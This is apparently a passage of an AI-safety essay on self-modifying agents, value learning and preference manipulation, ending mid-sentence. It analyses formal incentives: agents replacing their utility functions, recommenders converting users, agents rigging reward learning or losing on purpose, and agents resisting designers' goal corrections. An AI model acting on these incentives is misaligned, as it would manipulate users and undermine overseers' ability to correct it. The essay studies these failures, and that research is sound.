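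An agent is called "ignorant" when the score it maximises leaves out how modifying itself would affect its later actions, even if the agent understands self-modification perfectly well.

### Three agents at a chessboard

In the paper's example, a generally intelligent agent plays chess through a text interface. It submits moves such as "Knight F3" and receives the game state and a reward between 0 and 1. The reward depends on whether its move was legal and whether either side has just won. A bug in the interface lets the agent submit a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1.

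Suppose, using invented numbers, that the discount factor γ is 0.9, so a steady reward of r per step is worth 10r in total. Good chess earns 0.6 per step on average. An agent whose utility is always 1 has no reason to choose good moves, and earns only 0.1 per step.

| Agent | Value of keeping its utility function | Value of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 |
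| Realistic | 6 | 1.5 |

The hedonistic agent enters the command. Theorem 14 generalises this by showing that, for a hedonistic agent, any policy that always chooses the constant utility function is optimal, whatever else it does. Such a policy earns 1 at every step, or 1/(1 − γ) in total, and no policy can earn more. The result still holds if the agent correctly foresees its own later actions. In the worst case, the agent then cares only about surviving to keep collecting its score, although it might equally not mind being shut down.

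The ignorant agent is indifferent to self-modification. Theorem 15 shows that two policies have the same ignorant value if they differ only in the modification they make at one step. The calculation takes later actions from the original policy in either case, and neither the predictions nor the utility function depends on the modification, so both policies lead to the same predicted future. The agent therefore has no reason to enter or avoid the command, and could damage itself as carelessly as the rover.

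The realistic agent doesn't enter the command because its successor would play badly, and the agent rates that play by its current utility function. The 1.5 in the table is 0.6 for the good move the agent makes alongside the command plus 0.9 for everything afterwards.

By Theorem 16, if the first policy, π_1, is optimal by the realistic value, every later policy the agent adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the *first* utility function as those π_1 would have chosen. The proof is by induction. Suppose the policy at step t acts optimally but installs a successor that would act badly after some observation e′. Installing π_1 instead would be at least as good after every observation and strictly better after e′. Every observation has a probability above zero in the model, so installing π_1 has a strictly higher expected value. This contradicts the assumption that the policy at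 step t acts optimally.

Theorem 16 improves on Hibbard's result because it doesn't need his rule about ties. Proposition 4 shows only that some optimal policy never modifies itself, which is also true for ignorant agents. If keeping and changing its utility function both scored 6, an ignorant chess agent that followed Hibbard's rule would keep it, but only because of the rule. Under Theorem 16, a realistic agent can break ties in any way, and any modification it makes will still be harmless according to its initial utility function.

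The theorem holds only for histories that the agent actually reaches. If the chess agent has opened with its king's pawn, it can install a successor with terrible instructions for games that began with the queen's pawn, since it isn't playing such a game. The guarantee covers every reply the opponent might make, but not positions that the agent's own choices have ruled out. This gap would matter if a fault made the agent play a move it hadn't chosen.

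### The parallels

Putting a person's preferences in place of the agent's utility function gives the designs from earlier sections.

| Self-modifying agent | Utility function that rates the future | Policy that it expects to choose later actions | Counterpart for a person's preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Later ones | Present or later | Future-preference agent |
| Ignorant | Present one | Present | TI-ignoring agent |
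| Realistic | Present one | Whichever is then in force | TI-considering agent |
| Unable to change its utility function | First one | First | Initial-preference agent |

The match in the top row is loose. The hedonistic formula rates a step by the utility function that follows it, so a video that converts Bob would score 100, whereas real-time scoring gives it −100. A hedonistic video system would therefore convert Bob even with one step left, as the final version did. It would also be more limited than the chess agent, which can install a utility function that rates everything at the maximum, because it could only give Bob preferences that he can be brought to have.

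The bottom two rows differ less for machines than for people. The 2016 model considers only changes that the agent makes to itself. A realistic agent that can always keep its first utility function scores as well on that function as an agent that can't change it. Alice's preferences also change because of her friends, her doctor and her age, and a TI-considering assistant can prevent only some of these changes. The two designs behave differently when her preferences change anyway.

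### People act on their preferences

In the 2016 model, changing the agent's utility function has no direct effect on the world. The change matters to ignorant and realistic agents only because it changes their later actions. Likewise, a person's preferences determine what the person does.

Bob's friend, who had a 1/2 chance of converting him, shows how much depends on this. In the original example, the initial-preference and TI-ignoring systems left the friend alone, because they expected to show Bob no videos even if he was converted. Now suppose that the conversion lasts and that converted Bob finds the videos himself. Natural Bob rates each step spent watching them at −100, whoever chose the video. For both systems, leaving the friend alone is now worth

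10 + ½ × (10 + 10) + ½ × (−100 − 100) = −80

while blocking the friend is still worth 10.

| Agent | Leave the friend alone, Bob watches only what the system shows | Leave the friend alone, converted Bob also watches by himself | Block the friend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial-preference | 30 | −80 | 10 |
| TI-ignoring | 30 | −80 | 10 |
| TI-considering | −80 | −80 | 10 |
| Real-time | 120 | 120 | 10 |

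The TI-ignoring system still plans as if its own later actions will serve natural Bob, but this no longer helps because the harm comes from Bob's actions. In the diagram, a path now runs from blocking to Bob's later preferences, then to what he watches, and then to the score by his first preferences. The guarantee that a TI-ignoring agent gains nothing by influencing preferences depended on there being no such path.

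In the original example, a promise by the system to show no videos would have made it safe to let Bob see his friend. Here that promise makes no difference, and all three systems that score by natural Bob's preferences will block the friend even when the risk of conversion is quite small. With a hundred steps left, a 1/550 chance is enough, whereas in the original example it was enough only for the TI-considering system.

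Suppose Bob starts out influenced and would turn off the videos if he lost interest. A system that uses his initial preferences may then block a friend who could talk him out of the theories, because its score depends on him continuing to watch. It had no reason to block the friend when it could keep showing Bob the videos whether or not he wanted them.

Hibbard's proposition similarly assumes that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program. That is plausible for software on a well-protected computer. But Bob's friends can do both to some extent, since they can guess what he wants and treat him accordingly, and they can change what he wants by talking to him.

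Because of how a person acts, changing their preferences can also lead to a better outcome as judged by their original preferences. This can't happen in the 2016 model, where an optimal agent already does whatever is best by its first utility function, so a successor with different goals could do no better. Charlie's assistant can't drink water for him, so it gained by raising his target from 2 units to 3.

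*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), which studies goals that allow people to update them, gives a definition that separates these cases. It caps the value of a future in which the goal has changed, measured by the original goal, at the value of the same future with the goal preserved. If the cap changes which actions are optimal, the original goal gives an incentive to tamper with it. For Charlie, the cap lowers the value of persuasion from 0 to −1, the same as doing nothing, so his initial preferences give the assistant such an incentive. Capping the score would remove the assistant's reason to make Charlie anxious. It would not help Bob's friend, because there the system is avoiding a loss and the cap only removes gains.

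How badly the assumption fails depends on the service. If a music app is the only way Alice listens to music, a new taste for jazz may affect little besides what the app plays. But if an assistant deals with her health, money or friendships, a change in her preferences can affect much more than what the assistant does, and designers would most want a guarantee in these areas.

### Preferences about future preferences

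Modification independence also prevents a utility function from rating modifications themselves. Everitt, Filan and colleagues ruled out such ratings because penalising all self-modification would also discourage useful changes, such as a rewrite that lets the program reach the same decisions faster. Theorem 16 makes the penalty unnecessary for realistic agents.

People do have views about what they should come to want. Suppose that natural Bob would hate to be a conspiracy theorist even if he never watched another video, and takes 30 points off for each step he would spend as one. Let the conversion last, but have Bob watch only what the system shows him. A TI-ignoring system, which still expects to show him nothing, now values leaving the friend alone at

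30 − ½ × (30 + 30) = 0

and blocking the friend at 10. It blocks the friend, even though its forecast leaves out every video that it would later show. Bob's later preferences have become part of what his present preferences rate, so the state-based assumption fails.

This may be what natural Bob wants, which would be a reason for the system to do it, but that depends on which kinds of change he objects to. He may dread being worn down by a stream of hidden messages but want to stay open to a friend with a good argument. A penalty on being converted treats the two alike. To tell them apart, the score would need to depend on how his preferences changed as well as on which preferences resulted.

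Even a realistic agent is not guaranteed to preserve its goals if its utility function can rate modifications. For example, if Alice wanted to enjoy vegetables and could edit her own tastes, she would change them while still judging the future by what she wants now, as Theorem 16 requires.

*Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls wishes about one's own future preferences "meta-utilities". It notes that they are easy to add to decision theory, but argues that people are more complicated than this. Someone who drives to the shop a hundred times may come to value the route for itself, not just as a means of getting there, and miss it after moving to another city. Books and films also permanently change people's principles. A designer who wrote down Alice's wishes about her future preferences would probably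 find that those wishes changed too, for reasons the formula didn't include.

### Whether the goal is worth preserving

Everitt, Filan and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its initial utility function and tacitly assume that this function captures what its designers want. Under that assumption, preserving the agent's goals is a safeguard. The chess agent's designers wanted it to play chess, so a change that stops it from trying to win damages it.

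The argument for preservation applies equally to bad goals. The supplement's example is an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. If it reflects on this goal, it will see that having it leads to more giant cheesecakes, which is what it wants. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, finds a bias towards preserving desires even among agents whose desires are randomly selected. Influenced Bob also has a reason to preserve his preferences, because wanting conspiracy videos helps ensure that he keeps seeing them. So the fact that an agent would preserve its preferences is no evidence that they are worth preserving.

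A machine's designers had something in mind, so we can say what would count as a mistake in its goals. But a realistic agent will resist having such a mistake corrected, as the TI-considering agent did when it avoided the user and kept collecting rocks. Everitt, Filan and colleagues also note that if the utility function changes as a realistic agent learns what people want, the agent will have an incentive to turn itself into one that no longer learns. Alice has no designer whose intentions could show that her preferences when the assistant was deployed were the right ones. Protecting those preferences against every later change is lock-in, and an assistant with an incentive to stop learning about her would make it worse.

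It is also unclear whether someone who gives up a goal has made a mistake. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that abandoning a goal is never irrational merely because it makes the goal harder to achieve. An agent can take the steps the goal requires while it has the goal, and afterwards it no longer has that goal. *How it could not be instrumental to preserve any goal*, a comment defending this argument, accepts that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely. It denies only that giving up the goal is irrational for that reason.

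In one example, Marian needs two days to paint a wall blue. She will lose the goal after the first day unless she presses a "goal preserve" button, and she doesn't press it. A critic in the online discussion of *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* replies that she was irrational when she made that decision, because she still wanted the wall to be blue and knew that this required pressing the button. Another commenter suspects that the paper comes close to Theorem 14, because it doesn't judge the future by the present goal. One author answers that they don't claim agents will change their goals, only that it wouldn't be irrational if they did.

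The critic seems right about an agent that cares now about how the wall will look. But the 2016 theorems don't show that every rational agent is like this, because their conclusions follow from an assumed way of scoring the future.

Alice's instruction to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food is much like pressing Marian's button. If the critic is right, Alice had good reason to give the instruction, which gives the assistant some reason to follow it. Most preference changes are different because nobody asked for the old preference to be kept. If Alice gradually loses interest in a hobby, for example, an assistant that revives that interest isn't correcting an error in her reasoning.

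Like current-preference agents, people judge possible changes in themselves by what they currently value, as noted in the supplement. But they do it for themselves, over years, with arguments and experiences they couldn't have listed in advance. An assistant that keeps Alice's preferences from changing takes over that process from her.

### An agent whose own goal never changes

The table of parallels compares a machine's utility function with a person's preferences. An assistant for Alice or Bob involves both, and keeping one stable doesn't keep the other stable.

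A video system might have the permanent goal "satisfy whatever Bob wants at the time". Bob's preferences are then part of the system's environment, and the system's utility function is a fixed rule for rating histories in which those preferences may change. This rule fits the 2016 model if the ratings are rescaled to lie between 0 and 1 and we assume that the system can observe what Bob wants. If the system is also realistic, Theorem 16 applies and the system will keep this goal.

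It will also convert Bob. With γ at 0.9 and no end date, leaving him alone is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in the original ratings. Showing him videos forever is worth

−100 + 0.9 × 100/(1 − 0.9) = 800

So the system is a realistic agent for its own goal and a future-preference agent for Bob's preferences. The theorem's assumptions all hold, because they concern the system's utility function, which Bob's behavior doesn't change.

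The chess example has a similar gap. Everitt, Filan and colleagues point out that Theorem 16 doesn't stop the agent from altering the chess program so that it gives high rewards for lost games. This would change the observations that go into the utility function but not the function itself. In the video example, Bob corresponds to the chess program.

Hibbard's remedy for agents that falsify their own observations is to have the agent rate its model of the world instead. The agent then does worse if it spoils the information that the model depends on. In one of his examples, an agent earns utility by matching a changing variable in its environment. Overwriting its own view of that variable would lower its long-run average from 0.875 to 0.5, so it doesn't. A video system built this way would have no reason to fake Bob's ratings. But it would still have a reason to convert him, because a converted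 Bob really does want the videos and an accurate model of him would include that.

Goal preservation also gives the system a reason to resist being fixed. Suppose that before it shows the first video, its designer offers to replace its goal with natural Bob's preferences. With the new goal, the system would leave Bob alone, which is worth 100 by its present goal, compared with 800 if it refuses. If the designer instead left it running and later inspected its code, the goal would be unchanged since deployment, but Bob would be a satisfied conspiracy theorist.

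## Can an agent be scored by preferences it cannot influence?

The video system's goal never changed, but it depended on Bob's preferences, which the system could change. Scoring outcomes by his initial preferences prevents the system from raising its score by changing what he wants, but it also ignores everything he later comes to want. Several designs try to do better by scoring outcomes with a standard the agent can learn about but can't alter.

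### Why an agent might steer what it learns

In 2011, Daniel Dewey proposed value learners, agents that start out unsure of their values and learn them from experience. Armstrong (2015) points out in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* that such an agent has to act while it is learning, so it already has some values and can serve them by influencing what it learns next. It could choose people who will give convenient answers, question people when they are tired, or ask leading questions.

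His example is an agent that doesn't know whether it should bake cakes or kill people, and thinks each is equally likely to be right. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths, and it can ask for guidance first. If it doesn't ask, it causes three deaths, for an expected score of ½ × 3 = 1.5. If it asks, it follows the answer. By its present, undecided values, one cake is worth ½ and three deaths are worth 1.5, so asking is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × 1.5 = 1. The agent doesn't ask, for the same reason that a TI-considering agent avoids correction.

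One remedy is to rate each possible future by the values the agent would have learned in it:

Σ P(w | a) × P(u is right | w) × u(w), over all worlds w and candidate values u

where a is the action. Asking is now worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = 2, so the agent asks. But suppose it can predict that the answer will be "cake". Asking then leads to one cake, worth 1, while not asking leaves it undecided and still yields 1.5. The agent avoids the question even though it knows the answer. If it could make three cakes or cause one death, it would be eager to ask, and would give up some utility to get the answer.

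The problem is that the agent can predict which way its values will change. An ideal reasoner can't predict which way its beliefs will change, because if it knew what the evidence would show, it would already believe it. Armstrong proposes a similar rule for values, "conservation of expected ethics", under which no action may change the expected probability that given values are right.

This rule must also hold conditionally on any other fact. Suppose the agent doesn't yet know whether cakes or deaths will be easier to produce, and expects to be told that the right option is the harder one. Being told this leaves cake and death equally likely to be right on average. But the agent does better if it isn't told, because it can then make three of whatever is easier and score 1.5 instead of 1.

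Armstrong didn't know how to build an agent that met the full condition, and thought the condition might be too strong to be useful. He offered a cruder solution, in which the agent receives an amount that offsets whatever it would otherwise expect to lose or gain when its values change. The agent then has no reason to encourage or prevent the change, and plans as if its values will stay the same. It is much like a TI-ignoring agent and also lacks foresight, since it would sacrifice anything it will value later for a tiny gain now.

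### Rigging the answer

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define two conditions that a learning process can meet. It is unriggable if the agent's choice of policy can't change the expected reward function, meaning the average of the candidate reward functions weighted by their probabilities. It is uninfluenceable if the right reward function R depends only on which environment μ the agent is in, so that the agent's history h serves only as evidence about μ:

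P(R | h) = Σ P(R | μ) × P(μ | h), over all environments μ

The environment here includes how people would respond to anything the agent might do. An uninfluenceable process is always unriggable. Everitt and colleagues use "uninfluenceable" for the weaker condition, unriggability, but the two remedies they describe are meant to achieve the stronger one.

Armstrong and colleagues give the example of a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and accepts the answer. Banking is easier to succeed at, so it earns 10, while medicine earns 1.

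| What the child expects | Learning process |
|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, but the child doesn't know which | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | Riggable |

If the parents agree, asking either one reveals a fact that was already settled. If they answer independently, each career has a probability of ½ whichever parent the child asks, so the child can't make either career more likely. But when the parents happen to disagree, the answer still depends on whom the child asked. In the riggable case, the child can choose a career by deciding which parent to ask.

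Now suppose that asking the mother loses the child 1 point, whichever career is right. Banking then earns 9 points and medicine 0 if the child asks her, but 10 and 1 if the child asks the father. Asking the father is better by either standard. However, a child who maximises expected reward asks the mother, because she will say banker, which earns 9, while the father will say doctor, which earns 1.

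An optimal agent with an unriggable process never chooses a policy that is certain to do worse than another by every reward function it might learn. Armstrong and colleagues also prove a converse. For any riggable process, some relabeling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages makes the optimal agent choose such a policy. A riggable process may therefore seem harmless only because of the particular rewards involved.

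An unriggable process can still give an agent bad incentives. In another of their examples, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent earns a point if its side wins. Before the toss, it can reverse which side's victory earns the point without changing which side it will play. White's victory still earns the point with probability ½, so the process is unriggable. But the agent makes the switch because it then earns the point by losing, and losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

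The paper's main theorem is that, if the set of possible environments is large enough, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable equivalent that gives the same expected reward function after every history, and therefore the same optimal behaviour. But the equivalent process may use strange reward functions. In one such process for the child whose parents answer independently, if both parents would answer "banker", the right reward is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. The theorem also applies to the chess agent, which would still lose on purpose. So the fact the agent is learning has to be one that it can't change and also the one the designer meant.

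### Treating preferences as an unknown constant

The most direct way to meet the stronger condition is to assume that the person has one true θ, which the agent never observes, and to score every outcome by it. Everything the person says or does is then evidence about θ. Everitt and colleagues call this direct learning and cite cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2016, as an example. In the grid with the mistaken reward function, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to them as soon as possible to find out whether to collect rocks or diamonds.

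According to Claim 4, a direct learner's only instrumental goal concerning the person's data is to make the data more informative about θ. This requires that the data affect the world only through the agent, reveal nothing else about what will happen next, and don't enter the ratings themselves. Alice's requests may not meet these conditions if, for example, she makes them in front of friends who then change their plans.

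Even when the conditions hold, an agent can go too far to get information. Everitt and colleagues mention an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. Suppose Alice would rate the right dinner at 2 and the wrong one at −3, and the assistant thinks salad and burgers are equally likely to be the right one. Guessing scores −0.5 per dinner on average and knowing scores 2, so over a hundred dinners, knowing adds 250 points. If it had no gentler way to find out, the assistant would use any method that took fewer than 250 points off the score. Counting Alice's dislike of interrogation in the score helps only if the assistant knows about that dislike beforehand, and a large enough benefit will still outweigh it.

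A direct learner also depends on the designer's assumptions about how θ produces the data. Nobody observes θ, so the agent can't check these assumptions against experience. If it assumes that Bob requests videos only when his true preferences favour them, it will misread requests that its own videos caused. It won't have planned to mislead itself, because under its own model its actions can't shift its beliefs in a predictable direction. The opposite mistake is to ignore a sincere request as uninformative.

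Everitt and colleagues assume a fixed intended task throughout, so their claim doesn't cover a person who changes. If a direct learner's user does change, it will treat her new requests as further evidence about the same θ. Suppose each of Alice's requests matches her preferences 80% of the time. If the agent starts at even odds, ten requests for salad raise the odds that she is health-minded to about a million to one. If she then starts to prefer burgers, it takes about seventeen more requests, on average, to bring the odds back to even. Until then, the agent acts much like an initial-preference agent, and afterwards it concludes that Alice had probably never been health-minded.

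The designer could tell the agent that θ changes over time and have it estimate each θ_t. But the agent can affect θ_t, as the video system did with Bob, and learning θ_t accurately does not prevent this. Alternatively, the designer could define θ as something deeper that stays constant, such as what Alice would want on reflection, and treat her changing requests only as evidence of it. Claim 4 could then apply again, but the designer would have to decide how a request for a burger bears on what Alice would want on reflection, and no data could show whether that decision was right.

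### Asking what the person would have wanted

Armstrong and colleagues describe another approach with a thought experiment about an envelope. If an agent is instructed to maximise the reward described in the envelope an hour ago, it can't influence what that reward is. If the instructions refer to what the envelope will say in an hour, the agent can write its own reward. But if they refer to what the envelope would have said in an hour had nobody turned the agent on, the agent again can't influence the reward. It can still write in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about what would have been there.

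The same method makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a baseline policy, and the agent works out which reward function the process would probably have produced if the agent had followed that policy. Since the baseline is fixed, that reward function depends only on the environment.

The test of the method used a grid version of the career example, in which the agent earns 10 points for reaching money or 1 for reaching a stethoscope, and loses 0.1 per move. The father is one square away and the mother is two squares away in the opposite direction. The baseline policy is to go to the mother, so her answer counts as correct. An agent that has asked neither parent averages the two reward functions. Each set-up was run 1,000 times with a standard Q-learning method.

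| Expected answers | Standard agent | Score by its own standard | Score by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banker, father doctor | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Independent | Asks the father and does what he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

In the first row, the standard agent knows what the mother will say but has to visit her for the answer to count. In the second, it knows either parent would say "doctor", so it avoids them both. The counterfactual agent makes neither mistake, because it can act on a predicted answer without hearing it.

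For a person whose preferences change, the natural choice is to score each step by the preferences they would have had at that step under the baseline. Carroll and colleagues write this as the natural-shifts objective, with inaction as the baseline:

Σ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R(S_t; θ), over all steps t and all values of θ

Natural Bob would stay natural if the system did nothing, so the system leaves him alone. Influenced Bob would return to his natural state after one step without intervention, so the system shows him one video, which he wants, and then stops. A system that used his initial preferences would show him videos forever. The objective also accounts for Alice losing interest in salad by the third dinner, which would have happened without the assistant.

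Read literally, though, the formula averages over everything that might have happened under inaction, regardless of what did happen. Suppose there was a 10% chance that a friend would win Alice over to healthy eating, whatever the assistant did, and that this has now happened. She now rates a salad at 2 and a burger at −3. The formula still gives 90% of the weight to her old ratings, −1 for a salad and 2 for a burger, so a burger scores 1.5 and a salad −0.7. The counterfactual design in Everitt and colleagues avoids this because the agent uses actual events as evidence about what would have happened under the baseline.

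Their Claim 5 is that such an agent has only one instrumental goal concerning the person's actual preferences, which is to make them more informative about the counterfactual ones. This could give the agent a mild reason not to disturb Bob, since his actual preferences are the best guide to his undisturbed ones when he is left alone. But the claim requires preferences to be private, uninformative and state-based, and Charlie's aren't private. If the assistant did nothing, he would keep his original aim, so the assistant still gains by making him anxious.

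A natural-shifts agent also fails to protect Derek. If the assistant did nothing, he would never try being a poet and would go on wanting to be one. Carroll and colleagues point out that the agent therefore pushes him to become a poet. It then keeps him in that life, because the Derek who never became a poet doesn't know how much he would hate it.

### Requiring preferences to take their natural course

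Carroll and colleagues also consider prohibiting influence altogether. The agent maximises real-time reward, but may choose only policies under which the sequence of preferences has the same probability distribution as it would if the agent did nothing. This rules out converting natural Bob, pushing Derek into poetry and making Charlie anxious, whether the influence is a means or a side effect.

The constraint also rules out most of what an assistant might usefully do. If Alice's assistant suggests a recipe and she comes to like lentils slightly more than she otherwise would have, it has broken the constraint. In most of the examples Carroll and colleagues examine, the only optimal policy left is to do nothing. A designer could allow small deviations, but would need a way to measure them and a limit on their size. Small changes could also add up over the years.

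The constraint also has a gap, since it fixes how likely each sequence of preferences is but not the circumstances in which it occurs. Suppose that under inaction Bob has a ½ chance of meeting a friend who will convert him. The system could block the friend whenever he turned up and convert Bob itself whenever he didn't. Bob would still be converted half the time, so the constraint would allow this policy. The system would gain from it if Bob watched more videos when his friend wasn't around. The chess agent made the same kind of switch after confirming that the odds would stay equal.

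### Leaving out gains that run through preferences

The natural-shifts agent manipulated Charlie because it replaced his preferences only in the rating. In its forecast, the real, anxious Charlie still drank more water. A path-specific objective replaces his preferences in the forecast too. Farquhar and colleagues divide the world into ordinary parts and "delicate" ones, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. To evaluate an action, the agent predicts its effects on everything ordinary, but gives the delicate parts the values they would have had after some default action:

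score of a = E[U if the agent does a, with θ as it would be after the default action]

The designer can set θ in three ways: by simulating how preferences would develop under a trusted baseline policy, by assuming a simple rule for how they develop, or by holding them at their present value. In each case, θ must not depend on the action being evaluated, so the action cannot affect the score through θ.

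With Charlie's aim held at 2, he drinks 1 unit in the forecast whatever the assistant says, so the assistant gains nothing by worrying him. The objective also helps in the harder version of the friend example, where converted Bob finds the videos himself. Both the initial-preference and the TI-ignoring systems blocked the friend there. If Bob's preferences stay natural in the forecast, leaving the friend alone scores 30 and blocking scores 10, as in the original version. However, the agent would still encourage Derek to become a poet, because he would keep his ambition in the forecast.

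Farquhar and colleagues demonstrate the method in a small grid world where an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, and the agent can barge them into a river. The person's position is the delicate part of the state. The last column adds an 11-point penalty for barging that the agent doesn't know about.

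| Agent | What it does | Reward | Reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Barges, then takes the short way | 10 | −1 |
| Path-specific | Takes the long way | 1 | 1 |
| Path-specific, with 10% random actions | Usually the long way, but the short way if the person is in the river | 1.43 | 0.9 |

The path-specific agent forecasts that the person will stay on the path even if it barges into them, so in its forecast barging never opens the short way. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short way. The researchers consider this flexibility desirable in many cases. A similar agent for preferences wouldn't set out to convert Bob, but if it converted him by accident and used his current preferences in its forecasts, it would start showing him videos.

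The researchers acknowledge that a designer could have penalised barging here. The method is meant for cases where nobody can say what the penalty should be, such as a recommender's effect on its users' tastes. Their second experiment uses a simulated recommender built by David Krueger and colleagues, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users who click on an article become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in whatever they see. Small neural networks learn to predict clicks over 2,000 steps, and every ten steps the training process replaces the worst networks with copies of the best. This selection favours networks that attract predictable users and make their tastes even more predictable.

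The researchers changed the score used for selection to stop rewarding changes in taste. They tried all three ways of filling in the users' tastes, with a recommender that picked articles at random as the baseline policy. Over 100 runs, each version reduced the drift in tastes compared with ordinary training, and the random baseline did slightly better than the other two. Prediction accuracy barely fell, and training took less than 15% longer. Users' loyalty changed about as much as before, as the researchers intended, because they regard earning loyalty through good service as legitimate.

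Tastes still drifted. Even a recommender that chose at random caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. An accurate recommender shows people the same topics more often, so it causes more drift. Some of the drift was therefore a side effect of recommending well, and removing the incentive couldn't prevent it. Farquhar and colleagues note that the same could happen with articles that suit someone's present outlook but would also radicalise them.

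A designer worried about such effects could add the no-influence constraint, but the system would then probably do very little. It seems more practical to use a path-specific objective to remove the incentive and monitor separately for harmful drift, although someone would still have to decide which drift was harmful.

### Who chooses the baseline

Most of these remedies require specifying how the person would have developed without the agent's influence. In the career grid, the mother's answer was correct only because the baseline policy went to her. If that policy had gone to the father, his answer would have been correct, and the same agent would have scored differently.

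For a recommender, inaction could mean an empty page, a chronological feed, or random articles, and each would affect users' tastes differently. Without her assistant, Alice might have used a competitor's assistant or relied on advertisements to decide what to eat. If she would have relied on advertisements, a natural-shifts assistant would serve the preferences they would have given her, even if she had never seen them.

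Carroll and colleagues accept that inaction is hard to define in practice, but still find it useful for analysing what an objective rewards. They add that designers should be especially cautious about influence where nobody can define inaction clearly. The recommender experiment is somewhat reassuring because three different choices of inaction reduced drift by similar amounts, but the simulated tastes changed slowly and in a simple way.

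A baseline also limits how much good the agent can do. Diana would stay tired if her trainer did nothing, so a natural-shifts trainer scores every step by what tired Diana wants, and never nudges her. Carroll and colleagues object that neither the natural-shifts objective nor the no-influence constraint gives an agent credit for helping someone develop further than they would have alone. This is a serious drawback for a tutor or a therapy chatbot, whose purpose is to change people.

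Path-specific objectives allow a partial reply, because the designer decides which parts of the person are delicate. A tutor could earn credit for what a student learns but not for changes in the student's politics, just as the recommender could earn loyalty. But learning history may well change someone's politics, and Farquhar and colleagues call the choice of what to treat as delicate a complicated ethical decision. The designer still has to decide which changes are legitimate, but does so when listing the delicate variables instead of when writing the reward function.

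### Estimating preferences that nobody has

Even with an agreed baseline, the agent has to estimate hypothetical preferences, such as those Alice would have after five years without an assistant. A company could observe similar people who don't use its product, but this would give it only their average preferences, and Alice may be unusual.

Path-specific objectives face a further problem beyond the first step. To score a one-sided feed, a recommender would need to know what a user would click after a month of that feed if their opinions had developed as they would have under a balanced one. No experiment can show this, because nobody can read one feed for a month and have their opinions shaped by the other. Farquhar and colleagues report that these effects can't in general be identified from experimental data, though they can in a simulation or with extra assumptions. They argue that even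 a poor estimate removes the agent's incentive to manipulate the person, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the agent's action. An agent using a poor estimate might still serve the person badly.

Updating the estimate from Alice's later statements could accidentally break that condition, just as refitting the click predictor did for the recommender. Leaving her statements out avoids this, but errors in the estimate then go uncorrected. Everitt and colleagues are more hopeful where people change in regular ways that are the same with and without the agent, because the agent can then learn these regularities and use them to work out what would have happened. They say one advantage over direct learning is that nobody has to specify how true preferences produce the data.

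They also note that a counterfactual agent may ignore a real correction that wouldn't have occurred under the baseline. Suppose the assistant introduces Alice to running, and after injuring her knee she tells it she no longer wants to run. If she would never have taken up running without the assistant, its estimate of what she would have wanted may not include that objection.

This makes it important for people to be able to change the learning process itself. But Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so designers have to decide a great deal in advance. Everitt and colleagues suggest a compromise in which the agent plans with an uninfluenceable process but is TI-ignoring about changes to that process. The agent can then prepare for several things Alice might turn out to want, and it has no reason to stop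 her from replacing the process. If its estimates went wrong, she could switch it to serving her present preferences. It would then accept her objection to running, but it would also follow her preferences even if its own side effects changed them.

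## Which of these objectives do real training methods resemble, and what have experiments found?

Designers' decisions about whose ratings to collect, when to collect them and how far ahead to optimise largely determine which preferences a system serves, though few designers explicitly choose among these objectives. Carroll and colleagues match common training methods to the objectives they most resemble.

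### From ratings to objectives

In most of these methods, developers learn a reward function from people's feedback, then train a system to maximise the total reward. θ isn't an input to the learned function, but each rating reflects the θ the rater had at the time. If people rate each step as it happens, the developers have in effect learned R(S_t; θ_t), and maximising the total is real-time scoring. If people judge the whole sequence of events after it ends, the ratings reflect θ_H. If developers record someone's preferences once and then train against that record, they are using θ_0.

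| Training method | When people give the rating | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| Recommender that maximises clicks over many steps | At each click | Real-time |
| Chatbot that maximises thumbs-up ratings over a whole conversation | After each reply | Real-time |
| Chatbot trained on one verdict per conversation | At the end | Final |
| Language model trained on annotators' comparisons of answers | After reading each answer | Final or one-step |
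| Chatbot trained in long simulated conversations against a fixed record of what the user wants | Before that training | Initial |

The fourth row describes the standard form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators compare answers and the model is trained to produce the kind they prefer. Its objective depends on what we count as a step. If each word is a step, the objective is final scoring, because the annotator judges the whole answer by the views they hold after reading it. An answer can then score well by flattering or persuading them as they read. If each answer is a step, the objective is one-step, because training optimises only the rating of the next answer.

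A chatbot trained this way in effect replans for each message and looks no further than its next reply, so it resembles a current-preference agent with a horizon of one. However, it can still gain by changing the reader's mind within that reply, as an agent trained for approval can.

Training on annotators' comparisons resembles final scoring less closely than training on clicks does. A click comes from the user whose preferences are at stake, but an annotator usually judges an answer to someone else. Training then rewards influence over the annotator, and it affects Alice only to the extent that the same tricks work on her. To call this final scoring, we also have to assume that annotators start each comparison in the same frame of mind and that the answer changes their preferences as they read. Carroll and colleagues admit that this stretches the idea of a preference change.

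The whole mapping also rests on three idealised assumptions:

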